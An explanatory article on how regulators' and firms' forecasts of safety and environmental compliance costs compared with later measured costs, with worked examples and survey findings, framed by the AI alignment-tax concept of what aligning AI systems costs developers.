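# Forecast and actual costs of safety and environmental mandates, and what they imply for the alignment tax

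## What a compliance cost forecast measures and how it is checked

Governments require firms to make many products and workplaces safer or cleaner. Carmakers must fit airbags, power companies must limit the sulfur dioxide they emit, and water utilities must remove arsenic from drinking water. A legal requirement like this is a mandate, and what the regulated firms spend to meet it, on equipment, operation and testing, is the compliance cost. Before a mandate takes effect, the agency that writes it forecasts this cost, and the firms that will have to pay often do too. Economists call such a forecast an ex ante estimate. An ex post estimate is made after the rule has taken effect, from evidence of what firms did and spent.

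Regulators and firms can forecast very different costs for the same safety device. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes US car safety rules, estimated that a driver's-side airbag would cost $220, while the industry estimated about $500, according to *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

People who work on AI safety face a similar question. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want, and the alignment tax is the extra cost, in money, time or lost performance, of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase in a 2019 talk, the earliest use in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The size of the tax affects whether developers are willing to pay it. If aligning a system destroyed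 all of its performance, the extreme that LessWrong's *alignment tax* page labels "Max Tax", a developer could only choose between an unaligned system and none. If the tax were zero, nobody would save anything by leaving a system unaligned. For a tax between these extremes, the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarizes two approaches that Christiano distinguishes, getting developers to pay it and reducing it. A developer or legislature that expects a heavy tax may refuse it before anyone has measured it. Safety and environmental mandates have a longer record, which can be used to check how such forecasts turn out.

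### Who makes the forecasts, and for what

In the United States, the agency's forecast is part of a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. In 1981 the Reagan administration began to require an analysis for every major rule and had the White House's budget office review it (Harrington and Morgenstern, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, 2004). A rule is major, roughly, if it will cost more than $100 million a year. The analysis is meant to help officials decide whether to regulate and how strictly. It also gives Congress, the courts and opponents of the rule specific claims to dispute.

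These purposes sometimes need different estimates. Some statutes require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that an industry can afford a rule, and an upper bound suits this purpose better than a best guess. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, EPA (2024) tells analysts to use central estimates even in these cases, because an upper bound makes the rule look worse than it is and can lead to weak standards. But Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that agencies sometimes intended their figure as an upper bound. Anyone who later finds that a forecast was too high needs to know whether it was meant as an upper bound or a central estimate.

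Cost forecasts also carry more weight in Washington than they did a few years ago. The White House, in its *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), still tells agencies to assess both costs and benefits, including those of not regulating. But Executive Order 14192, also from 2025, requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's cost with the savings. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that this in effect replaces the weighing of benefits against costs with a comparison of costs and cost savings. OIRA, the office that keeps the resulting budget, explains in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* that it treats rules as permanent unless an agency gives a good reason otherwise, and discounts at 7 percent a year. A forecast cost of $200 million a year therefore has a present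 value of about $2.9 billion ($200 million divided by 0.07), and an error of $10 million in the yearly figure changes the present value by about $143 million.

Firms present their own forecasts in written comments on a proposed rule, at hearings and in the press, usually to try to change the rule. Harrington and Morgenstern say that most of the detailed critiques of agencies' analyses come from organizations with a known point of view, which file them during the comment period for that reason. Firms may also dispute whether they can comply at all. In *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*, Fox Business reported that the trade group for nearly all the leading carmakers called a rule on automatic emergency braking "practically impossible".

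Still, Harrington and colleagues point out that firms generally know more than the agency about ways to comply, though they may honestly overestimate the cost because they have not yet put anyone to work on finding a cheap one. EPA sometimes uses cost figures from contractors, trade associations or advocacy groups, so an agency's forecast and an industry's forecast of the same rule may share some inputs. For car rules, GAO found that both sides used the same method, adding up component prices and then applying a markup for the manufacturer and dealer. They disagreed about production volumes, the markup and component costs. Because the agencies had set a level of performance without prescribing a design, nobody could yet be sure which components to include.

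### Which costs the forecast includes

A forecast may give a unit cost, which is the cost per car, per plant or per ton of pollution removed, or a total cost, which is the unit cost multiplied by the number of units the rule affects. The forecaster measures either cost against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. EPA (2024) defines it as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". The baseline is therefore also a forecast, and it can differ considerably from conditions on the day the rule passes. Suppose half of all new cars already have a safety device, and ordinary demand would raise that share to 80 percent within ten years. At that point, a mandate for all cars would be responsible for the device in only the remaining 20 percent of new cars, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 50 percent to the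 mandate.

Direct costs are, broadly, what regulated parties spend to comply. Indirect costs are those outside that spending, such as delay, managers' diverted attention, or an innovation that never happens. Authors draw the line in different places. EPA notes a usage in which "indirect" covers only costs to related markets, consumers and governments outside the rule, while Harrington and colleagues count diverted attention as a direct cost. It is therefore safer to compare the items than the labels. Harrington and colleagues adapted a list of items that Adam Jaffe and other economists drew up in 1995, and marked which ones agencies usually count.

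| Cost | Do agencies count it? |
|---|---|
| Capital, operation and maintenance, for firms and public bodies | Yes |
| Government monitoring and enforcement | Rarely |
| Legal and other transaction costs; waiting time | Sometimes |
| Effects on other pollution, natural resources, upkeep of other equipment, workers' health | Sometimes |
| Shifted management focus; disrupted production | No |
| Innovation in clean technology that the rule stimulates (a saving) | No |
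| Product substitution; discouraged investment; retarded innovation | No |
| Unemployment; plant closures | Sometimes |

Agencies sometimes include savings in their cost estimates. When EPA estimated the cost of emission standards for new cars, it credited the standards with better fuel economy and lower maintenance, because carmakers would comply by installing computerized fuel injection, which has both benefits. For its emission inspection program, EPA also counted fuel savings, but subtracted the value of the time motorists would spend waiting in line at testing stations.

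Agencies leave out the other items mostly because they lack data. Nobody has a credible way to predict how much one rule will distract a firm's managers, and it makes more sense to estimate slow effects on investment for regulation as a whole than for a single rule. It is hard to say how much the omission matters. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the entire US economy in which the long-run social cost of regulation exceeds direct spending by 30 to 50 percent, but they suspect that nobody can test such models, and they expect the economy-wide effects of most rules for a single sector to be negligible. Studies that use industry data to infer the hidden direct costs have reached conflicting results, even on whether those costs are positive or negative on balance. Joshi and colleagues (1997) found that each dollar of reported pollution spending in the steel industry was associated with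 a rise in total costs of up to $12. Morgenstern and colleagues (1998) found a rise of 80 cents across 11 industries, which would mean that savings elsewhere in production exceeded any costs the firms had failed to report.

If a rule raises the price of a product, some people stop buying it. The benefit they lose is a cost to society that does not appear in firms' accounts. Because firms sell less, they also spend less on compliance than a forecast that assumed the old volume of sales.

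A forecast and a later figure are comparable only if both cover the same items. Two ex post estimates of the cost of the low-emission vehicle standard differ widely, and Harrington and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the treatment of indirect costs.

### A $20 million forecast and five outcomes

Even after the list of items is settled, a forecast can be wrong in several ways, which Harrington and colleagues illustrate with an invented example. An agency plans to regulate an industry of 100 plants, each of which emits 100 units of pollution a day. The rule will cut each plant's emissions to 25 units a day, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The total cost is 100 × $200,000 = $20 million. Emissions fall by 100 × (100 − 25) = 7,500 units a day, so the cost is about $2,667 for each unit of daily emissions removed. A trade association later surveys the plants and might find any of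 the following.

| | Plants | Emissions per plant, before and after | Cost per plant | Total cost | Daily emissions cut | Cost per unit cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 100 → 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | 7,500 | $2,667 |
| Cheaper controls | 100 | 100 → 25 | $100,000 | $10 million | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| More plants | 150 | 100 → 25 | $200,000 | $30 million | 11,250 | $2,667 |
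| Cleaner plants at the start | 100 | 50 → 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | 2,500 | $8,000 |
| Smaller effect | 100 | 100 → 50 | $200,000 | $20 million | 5,000 | $4,000 |
| Several errors at once | 200 | 50 → 25 | $100,000 | $20 million | 5,000 | $4,000 |

(The printed original gives the cost per plant under "smaller effect" as $200, a slip for $200,000.)

People who complain that agencies overestimate costs generally mean the "cheaper controls" case, in which each plant paid half the forecast amount and everything else went as expected. In the case with more plants than expected, the agency forecast the cost per plant correctly but underestimated the total by $10 million.

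In the remaining cases the total cost is $20 million, as the agency forecast, so checking only the total would reveal no error. If the plants were cleaner at the start than the agency assumed, the industry paid the full forecast cost for a third of the expected reduction. It is debatable whether that makes the cost forecast bad, because each plant paid what the agency had predicted and got down to 25 units, but removing a unit of pollution cost three times the forecast. Under "smaller effect", the plants spent the money but stopped at 50 units, which can happen when a regulator prescribes a device that works poorly, or does not enforce the rule. When several errors occur together, they can cancel out in the total, as they did where the agency's forecast was too high per plant and too low per unit of pollution but exactly right overall.

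A claim that a forecast was accurate means little unless we know which quantity was checked. Harrington and colleagues count a forecast as accurate if the later figure falls within 25 percent of it or inside its stated error range. They judge unit cost and total cost separately, and their verdicts on the two differ. If total cost was lower than forecast because plants removed less pollution than expected, the agency probably overestimated the benefits too.

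Tradable emission permits make the total cost of compliance harder to calculate. The government sets the total reduction, and the market determines which plants make it. Observers can later see the permit price, which roughly equals the cost of removing the last and most expensive unit of emissions. Multiplying that price by all the units removed would normally overstate the total cost.

### Why the "actual" cost is also an estimate

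Few cost forecasts are ever checked. Agencies have little incentive to check them, as Harrington and colleagues remark, and the result might embarrass them. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. Eleven of those studies dealt with a single program, the trading of sulfur dioxide permits among power plants, because government agencies collect detailed data on individual power plants and their boilers. Nothing comparable exists for most other industries. Most of the 28 studies establish how firms complied, but only a few estimate an overall unit cost, and fewer still address the total cost.

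Some of these researchers estimated the cost by adding up its components, using prices and expert opinion, often with limited evidence. A study of vehicle emission inspections used repair data from one Arizona county, and a study of locomotive standards relied mainly on a single industry expert. Others applied statistical methods to plant or market data, which let them control for outside influences such as plant age, but they tended to answer narrower questions, for example why only some power plants installed scrubbers.

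Even with better data, researchers could not observe what would have happened without the rule. A forecaster has to estimate outcomes both with and without it, and only the first can be checked directly later. If a plant bought a filter in the year a rule took effect, for example, whether the filter is a cost of the rule depends on whether the plant would have bought one anyway, perhaps to satisfy a state law. If similar plants were not covered by the rule, a researcher can use them to estimate what would have happened without it, as EPA suggests, though a mandate that covers a whole country may leave no such plants. Even a purchase that the rule did cause can serve other purposes, as fuel injection did, and then someone has to decide how much of its price to attribute to the rule. Harrington and colleagues call the definition of a baseline to some degree arbitrary, since it depends on what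 the analyst believes would have happened otherwise.

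## How regulators' forecasts compared with later costs

Several groups of researchers have compared regulators' forecasts with later estimates, and most found that regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. At the two US agencies studied most, however, regulators underestimated unit costs about as often as they overestimated them. These findings are compatible because a rule's total cost can be lower than forecast, even if its unit cost is not, when the rule reaches fewer workplaces or removes less pollution than the agency expected.

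### A comparison of 28 rules

Harrington and colleagues published the final version of their comparison in 2000. It covers 28 rules, mostly from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates hazards in US workplaces. They looked only at direct costs and at the regulators' own forecasts. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3, by the 25 percent criterion described above. The other 11 forecasts were accurate or could not be classified from the evidence.

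EPA and OSHA often got the unit cost right, and when they missed, they were too low about as often as too high. In their 1999 draft, which has 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues break this down by agency. EPA's forecast of unit cost was too high for three rules and too low for four. OSHA's was too high for three and too low for two. State and foreign regulators did worse, with too high a unit cost in six of seven cases. (According to the draft's abstract, the forecast of total cost was too low for six rules. The draft's own table has two, and six is the number for unit cost.)

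OSHA's forecasts of total cost were much further off than its forecasts of unit cost. In the draft's rule-by-rule verdicts, OSHA's forecast of total cost was too high for six of eight rules and too low for one. EPA's was too high for four of ten and too low for one. In 2004, Harrington and Morgenstern wrote that they had found no bias in EPA's estimates but that OSHA usually overestimated costs substantially. That description fits OSHA's forecasts of total cost better than its forecasts of unit cost. Overestimates were also more common among the larger rules in the draft, so the tendency to overestimate would look stronger if each rule were weighted by its cost. The two underestimates of total cost were for small rules, EPA's ban on the pesticide aldicarb and an OSHA rule on the powered platforms that builders use on high-rises. OSHA expected the platform rule to save $1.7 million a year,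 but the result was between a saving of $600,000 and a cost of $400,000.

The three economists searched the literature and spoke with more than 50 experts to find rules for their sample. For each rule, they needed a forecast from an agency that knew how to analyze costs and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an academic or independent analyst. Several experts believed such evidence existed for a particular rule, but Harrington and colleagues could not find it. Their sample therefore consists of rules that somebody happened to have studied, and it is hard to know how well it represents other rules.

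The draft's sample clearly overrepresents rules that work through economic incentives, such as tradable permits or a charge for driving into a city center. These make up eight of its 25 rules but only a tiny fraction of all regulation. Permit prices are public, and economists like to study such rules. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight. Those seven include all three EPA rules whose unit costs were forecast too high, so among EPA's conventional rules in the draft, four unit-cost forecasts were too low and none was too high. Harrington and colleagues worry that they may have selected rules especially prone to overestimates. If they did, overestimates probably outnumber underestimates by less than 14 to 3 among ordinary rules.

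Regulators tended to underestimate how strongly people would respond to incentive rules. In 1975, Singapore began requiring a special license to drive downtown during the morning rush hour. Officials expected traffic to fall by 25 to 30 percent, and it fell by a third to a half. When Bergen, Norway, introduced a toll ring, traffic fell by 6 to 7 percent instead of the expected 3. Each unit of improvement therefore cost less than forecast. In the permit programs, this was partly because firms found cheaper ways to comply.

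Forecasts of total cost improved over time. The draft includes five federal rules from before 1981, when the White House began to review agencies' analyses, and the forecast total was too high for all five. For later federal rules, it was too high for five, too low for two and accurate for four. Harrington and colleagues attribute the improvement to better forecasts of how much pollution or exposure a rule would remove, and see no clear improvement in forecasts of unit cost. Five early rules are too few to show that the White House reviews were responsible.

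### Other surveys

The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett conducted the earliest survey in 1980 for EPA. It compared forecasts of capital spending under five 1970s rules with the spending that industry later reported. Simpson (2011) reports in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that three of EPA's five forecasts were too high. The forecasts ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it. The spending data covered whole sectors and were not broken down by rule, and Harrington and colleagues doubt that the data can support even a rough comparison.

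*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, examined OSHA's forecasts for eight rules issued between 1974 and 1989. Simpson writes that wherever the study gave numbers, the forecast exceeded the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues, citing the same study, mention an exception. OSHA forecast that limiting exposure to ethylene oxide would cost $23.7 million a year, and hospitals, where most of the exposed workers were, spent modestly more. They did more than the rule required, partly because managers feared lawsuits. To explain the overestimates, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that OSHA has to convince courts that a rule is feasible, so OSHA's analysts concentrated on conventional control equipment, which they could defend, and paid less attention to newer methods.

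The largest sample is in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a report to Congress by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers 47 rules that five federal agencies issued between 1975 and 1996, and compares a cost forecast with a later estimate for 40 of them. By the same 25 percent criterion, 16 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate. This slight tilt disappears if six energy efficiency standards for household appliances are left out, since 12 of the remaining forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 10 accurate. EPA's 18 forecasts split evenly among the three categories. Of the highway safety agency's eight forecasts, three were too high, two too low and three accurate, including the one for driver's airbags.

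The budget office found much less overestimation than Harrington and colleagues did, partly because it chose different rules. It left out state and foreign regulators, whose forecasts of unit costs had almost always been too high. It also left out two early OSHA rules, on asbestos and vinyl chloride, because their forecasts relied on industry figures. It included 13 pesticide restrictions from a single unpublished study. Fraas and colleagues note that only 5 of the 18 EPA rules were economically significant, so the sample provides little evidence about EPA's expensive rules.

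The two groups also judged some of the same rules differently. OSHA required engineering controls on coke ovens and in lead smelters that turned out not to be feasible. Harrington and colleagues count OSHA's forecasts of total cost as too high, because industry spent far less than forecast. The Office of Management and Budget counts them as too low, because full compliance would have cost more than OSHA thought.

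The European samples are very small, but they lean towards overestimates. Simpson summarizes three. MacLeod and colleagues (2006) applied the 25 percent criterion to eight United Kingdom rules and found five forecasts too high, two too low and one about right. Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) examined five European Union environmental rules. Four of the forecasts were at least twice the later cost, and the fifth was roughly equal to it. They also describe a Dutch comparison of eight rules under the country's 1988 environmental plan. Five of those forecasts were too high, but only one was as much as double the later cost. The eight forecasts totaled slightly over €12 billion, which was 13 percent too high. Oosterhuis and colleagues credit this unusual accuracy to good Dutch statistics.

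A cost forecast can be accurate in total but far off for individual industries. When Ontario required nine industrial sectors to monitor their wastewater, it forecast a total cost of 43.6 million Canadian dollars. The later figure was 50.9 million, and Harrington and colleagues counted the forecast as accurate. But the forecast for metal mining was too high by about 248 percent, and electric power companies paid almost twice what the province had predicted.

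More recent work has concentrated on why forecasts miss. In *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations*, EPA (2014) checked some of its own forecasts through four case studies of rules issued between 1995 and 2005, but it often lacked comprehensive information on what treatment technologies had cost. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) compiled nine case studies with 34 comparisons of forecasts and outcomes. He found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, with exceptions such as EPA's renewable fuel standard, which cost far more than forecast. However, many of the 34 comparisons concern pollution or behavior rather than costs, and Fraas and colleagues count only two of the project's EPA studies that examined costs after the fact.

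In their 2021 review, Fraas and colleagues found that for nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than EPA had expected, which could make a rule cheaper or more expensive. They consider the older evidence that regulators overestimated costs only suggestive, because many of the earlier surveys were unpublished, used rough proxies for cost, or drew on the same few studies. For example, Anderson and Sherwood (2002) found that EPA's forecasts for car and fuel rules were mostly too high, but they measured price changes rather than compliance costs. The surveys also overlap considerably, with Simpson counting nine rules that the Office of Management and Budget took from Harrington and colleagues, so they cannot be treated as independent evidence.

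Some summaries claim much larger overestimates than this record shows. *Do Environmental Regulations Cost as Much as We Think They Do?* (Monahan, McFatridge and Whittaker-Cumming 2018), a Canadian policy brief, reports that forecasts are often at least double the actual cost and sometimes ten times as high or more. It does not separate regulators' forecasts from those of industry, which has a reason to exaggerate. Regulators have also made overestimates this large, such as EPA's forecast for a restriction on the pesticide propargite in strawberry fields, which was 24 times the later cost. But the Office of Management and Budget describes the pesticide rules as relatively small in economic terms, and in its sample underestimates of their cost were about as common as overestimates.

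### Why the total was too high when the unit cost was not

Regulators have often overestimated how many plants a rule would affect or how much pollution it would remove. In the 1999 draft, Harrington and colleagues judged that agencies had overestimated the reduction in pollution or risk for 9 of the 25 rules and underestimated it for 4. The table shows how they judged the forecasts for five US rules.

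| Rule | Reduction in pollution or exposure | Unit cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in workplaces | Too high | Accurate | Too high |
| Cotton dust in workplaces | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Coke oven emissions in workplaces | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| Lead in workplaces | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| Cleaner-burning gasoline | Too high | Accurate | Too high |

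In 1972 OSHA limited the amount of asbestos in workplace air. Its consultant was about right on the cost of removing a given amount of asbestos, but assumed that workers were exposed to considerably more of it than they were, and so forecast about double the true cost. In 1974 an independent academic recalculated the cost as $75 million a year, and a 1980 study found that actual costs had been close to this figure.

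OSHA's cost forecast for its 1978 cotton dust standard was too high for several reasons. The agency expected the standard to cost the textile industry $1.4 billion in capital and $173 million a year to operate, but a later analysis put the figures at $269 million and $29 million. OSHA had overestimated the number of plants and workers that the rule would affect. Textile firms also modernized in the 1980s to meet foreign competition, and their new machinery made dust easier to control, which lowered the unit cost of compliance. They would presumably have bought much of that machinery without the rule, so OSHA's baseline was wrong as well.

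Baselines also shift because of events unrelated to the regulated industry's plans. The forecasts for the 1990 limits on sulfur dioxide left out about two million tons of reductions that would have happened without the limits. One cause was railroad deregulation, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the western states.

OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend about $91 million to meet the 1976 standard for coke ovens. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen later surveyed the three and found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million. They spent less than a tenth of the forecast largely because they had not fully complied, so the gap doesn't show how far OSHA overestimated the cost of compliance. Harrington and Morgenstern add that the innovations the industry needed did not appear, and that it had to be given relief from the rule. Harrington and colleagues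 point out that too low a forecast of unit cost can lead to too high a forecast of total cost, because firms may resist or delay a control that proves much more expensive than the agency thought, and then they spend less than forecast.

Under the 1978 lead standard, firms protected workers more cheaply than OSHA expected. OSHA had assumed they would clean the air in their plants with engineering controls, at a capital cost of $150 million, but by 1994 they had spent $20 million. They relied instead on respirators, other protective gear and better hygiene, and the air in the plants still contained more lead than the standard allowed. The new smelting processes that OSHA had counted on did not spread, and the only US smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. A collapse in lead prices after 1979 also drove some producers out of business, so fewer plants had to comply.

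Workers did get some protection from respirators, so the money was not wasted. But respirators are uncomfortable and inconvenient to wear. Harrington and Morgenstern discuss this burden for cotton dust, where OSHA considered a looser dust limit together with mandatory respirators for some workers. Unless employers raise wages to compensate, the burden does not appear in any firm's accounts, and a later estimate based on spending will leave it out.

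Exemptions and withdrawals lower the total cost of a rule, as noncompliance does. EPA forecast that cleaner-burning gasoline would cost refiners an extra 2.3 cents a gallon. In June 1998 the price difference was 2.0 cents in California, 2.3 in New York and 1.8 in Texas, so the per-gallon forecast was about right. But several states dropped out of the program, partly because people worried about the health effects of MTBE, a fuel additive, and the total cost was lower than forecast. In 1986 EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb and expected peanut farmers to lose about $70 million in the first year. It then gave farmers in several southern states emergency permission to use another pesticide, paraquat, which was more cost-effective than dinoseb. The farmers saved around $400,000 a year, though paraquat also damages the environment.

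The vehicle emission inspection program shrank even more. EPA had planned for it to cover 56 million vehicles, but in 1995 Congress stopped the agency from requiring centralized testing, and only a few states adopted the test EPA wanted. In those states, the cost per vehicle was slightly above the forecast, and repairs reduced emissions much less than EPA had expected. The Office of Management and Budget counts the cost forecast as accurate, but Harrington and colleagues count the unit cost forecast as too low, presumably because removing each ton of pollution cost more than EPA had said.

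### When the rule achieved less

When a rule costs less because it did less, Harrington and colleagues write, "Society pays less, and it gets less." In their 2004 paper, Harrington and Morgenstern say that both costs and benefits fell short of the forecasts mainly because rules were not fully implemented.

The Office of Management and Budget found that forecasts leaned towards overestimates more strongly for benefits than for costs. Of the 39 benefit forecasts it could check, 19 were too high, 2 too low and 18 accurate. Twelve of the accurate ones were for pesticide bans, where the benefit was measured as the amount of pesticide removed, and a ban removes all of it by definition. The overestimates include six OSHA safety rules from the 1990s. For three of them, on electric power generation, logging and scaffolds, later analysis found no benefit. For the other three, the forecasts were between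 two and ten times too high. OSHA has to assume in its analyses that every firm will comply, which may explain part of the error.

Morgenstern describes a less extreme example. EPA regulated toxic emissions from pulp and paper mills, and two economists compared mills covered by the rule with mills that were not. Chloroform releases fell almost exactly as EPA had predicted. Benzene and similar compounds fell by about half as much as predicted, and particulates did not fall significantly.

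Researchers disagree about whether regulators' forecasts, on balance, made rules look better than they were. The Office of Management and Budget found that the forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22 of the 47 rules it examined and too low for 14, which it considers consistent with the theory that organizations produce information favorable to their own actions. Harrington and colleagues found no such pattern in the cost per unit of benefit, and they reject the idea that EPA and OSHA systematically understate costs out of self-interest. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of rules. Harrington and colleagues included nine forecasts that did not come from federal agencies, and in seven of these the cost per unit of benefit turned out to be lower than forecast. The evidence from federal rules alone is less favorable to the agencies.

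### Softened rules and maximum-cost forecasts

Sometimes the forecast was for a different rule than the one the agency issued. US agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments on it before issuing the final version. Many people in Washington believe that agencies deliberately propose strict rules and expect to soften them later, partly to get a reluctant industry to reveal its costs. Morgenstern and Landy (1997) studied twelve EPA rules and found that all twelve had changed in ways that saved money. The agency might exempt part of an industry, for example, or allow more time to comply. Agencies make some changes only days before issuing the final rule, without involving their economists. If nobody revises the cost estimate to reflect these changes, it will be too high.

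It is not clear how often this happens. Harrington and colleagues say that many late changes to a rule never reach the final cost estimate, but their evidence is anecdotal and they know of no formal study. An older study of EPA's limits on industrial wastewater found that the agency loosened the limits between the first draft and the final rule but raised its cost estimates. So agencies do revise their estimates, though not always in the direction the change in the rule would suggest. The Office of Management and Budget expects the final analysis to describe the final rule. Fraas and colleagues avoid most of the problem by using only analyses of final rules.

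Agencies also meant some forecasts as upper bounds. In 1998, staff of the EPA division that wrote the wastewater limits told Harrington and colleagues that they normally tried to provide an upper bound. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to do this, since an estimate that was too low might endanger the rule in court.

An agency's cost estimate can also be an unintended upper bound. Many US statutes require the agency to base a standard on available, affordable technology. The agency picks a technology, estimates its cost, and sets the standard at a level the technology can meet. Firms may then comply in any way they like, and will use the agency's choice only if nothing else is cheaper. Out-of-date information can also push the estimate up. If the agency does not know that some plants have already installed controls, it will count equipment they no longer need to buy.

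People are also more likely to correct an estimate that is too low. The firms that will have to pay for a rule have a strong reason to object if an agency badly underestimates its cost, but nobody has as strong a reason to object to a large overestimate. OSHA forecast that metal foundries would spend $11.4 million a year to comply with its 1987 formaldehyde standard, but they spent about $6.0 million. The analysis had overlooked low-formaldehyde materials that were already on the market. Harrington and colleagues think someone would quite likely have caught such a mistake if it had made the rule look too cheap.

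These explanations are plausible, but they cannot account for as much of the overestimation as errors in quantity do. An agency that forecasts the maximum cost of a technology, or whose overestimates go uncorrected, should overestimate the unit cost as well as the total. But EPA's and OSHA's forecasts of unit cost were not consistently too high or too low. Either these pressures affected only some rules, or underestimates from other causes offset them. Harrington and colleagues say that their sample is too small to separate the causes.

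### Forecasting the savings from a repeal

An agency that wants to repeal a rule has to forecast its costs a second time, to estimate how much repeal would save. During the first Trump administration, an executive order required agencies to cut two existing rules for each new one. Fraas and colleagues note that the order did not explicitly require a retrospective analysis of the old rules. The agencies chose rules to repeal or revise and then estimated the savings.

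An agency that uses the original cost forecast to estimate the savings from repealing a rule repeats the forecast's errors. It may also count money that firms cannot get back. The Office of Management and Budget warned in 2005 that the savings from repealing a rule are not the reverse of the cost of adopting it, because firms have already paid for some of the equipment. Suppose OSHA had repealed the cotton dust standard after the mills had complied. The mills could not have recovered the $269 million they had spent on capital. They could have saved $29 million a year in operating costs, plus whatever they would have spent on replacing worn-out equipment. An agency using the original forecast would have claimed savings of $173 million a year in operating costs alone. Under the ten-for-one order of 2025, agencies offset the cost of a new rule with savings from repealing old ones, so an agency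 could use overstated savings to offset real costs.

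## Whether the forecasts are biased or only inaccurate

To measure accuracy, some surveys count how many forecasts were too high and how many were too low, while others divide each forecast by the later cost and average the ratios. Simpson, an EPA economist, argued in the 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2014, that neither measure can show bias. A forecasting method is biased if its errors do not average to zero over many rules. An unbiased method can still miss badly every time, as long as its overestimates and underestimates add up to the same amount of money.

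If the forecasts are biased upward, an agency should lower them before comparing costs with benefits, and more rules would then pass the comparison. If they are only inaccurate, lowering them would introduce a bias. Simpson considers it premature to lower the forecasts.

### Four rules and a correct average

Suppose three rules cost $60 million each and a fourth costs $220 million, for an average of $100 million. Nobody can tell beforehand which rule will be expensive, so the agency forecasts $100 million for each. The forecasts and the costs both total $400 million, so the agency is right on average. Yet three of its four forecasts are too high, by much more than the 25 percent that Harrington and colleagues allow. The average ratio of forecast to cost is (3 × 100/60 + 100/220) ÷ 4, or about 1.36, which makes it look as if the agency overestimated costs by 36 percent.

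The count is misleading here because the costs are skewed, with most somewhat below the average and one far above it. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost would be misleading even without skew. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the unbiased forecast is 100. The ratio is then either 100/50 = 2 or 100/150 = 0.67, which average 1.33. The average is above 1 because a cost 50 below the forecast raises the ratio by more than a cost 50 above the forecast lowers it. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average value of a curve that bends upward, such as 1/x, is higher than its value at the average x. If a rule turns out to cost almost nothing, its ratio can be large enough to dominate the average.

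### How skewed the costs are

One of Simpson's three reasons to expect skewed costs is that total cost is the product of two uncertain numbers. Suppose the cost per plant will be either $1 million or $3 million, the number of plants will be either 100 or 300, and all four combinations are equally likely. An agency that forecasts the averages, $2 million and 200 plants, predicts a total of $400 million. The possible totals are $100 million, $300 million, $300 million and $900 million, which average $400 million, but three of the four are below the forecast. An unbiased agency could therefore overestimate most totals even if, like EPA and OSHA, it overestimated unit costs no more often than it underestimated them.

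Simpson also uses a standard economic model of a firm that has to cut its pollution. With modest, symmetrical uncertainty about prices and technology, the firm's cost is below its average about 59 percent of the time. The remaining reason is that firms may usually find a cheap way to comply through innovation, but in the few cases where they don't, the cost may be very high.

How much this explains depends on the size of the skew. When Simpson lets unit cost and the number of units each vary evenly between zero and a maximum, about 60 percent of the totals are below average. Harrington and colleagues found 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates of total cost. If each miss had an even chance of being an overestimate, the probability of at least 14 in 17 would be about 0.6 percent. That probability rises to about 5 percent if the chance is 60 percent, and to about 35 percent if it is 75 percent,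 as in the four-rule example. The count would therefore suggest bias if the skew is mild but would be unsurprising if it is strong, and the surveys contain too few rules to show which is closer to the truth.

If skew were the explanation, underestimates should be rare and large. In the 1999 draft by Harrington and colleagues, both underestimates of total cost were for small rules, which is evidence against skew. But a sample of 25 could easily miss a rare expensive rule, and later research found one. EPA's renewable fuel standard created tradable credits for biofuel, and Morgenstern reports that in 2013 their prices exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent. Credit prices are an upper bound on the cost and probably reflected some speculation, but average prices also implied costs well above the forecast.

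### Comparing the totals

Comparing the sum of all the forecasts with the sum of the actual costs avoids both problems. One underestimate of $120 million then offsets three overestimates of $40 million, as it should if the question is whether errors average out. We also divide only once, after adding everything up, so a rule that turns out to cost almost nothing cannot inflate the result. The table compares the measures for the four invented rules and for 18 real pairs of forecasts and costs that Simpson collected. It counts any difference between forecast and cost as a miss.

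| Measure | Four invented rules | Simpson's 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts too high / too low / equal to cost | 3 / 1 / 0 | 10 / 7 / 1 |
| Average of forecast ÷ cost | 1.36 | 1.94 |
| Average of cost ÷ forecast | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Total forecast ÷ total cost | 1.00 | 1.17 |

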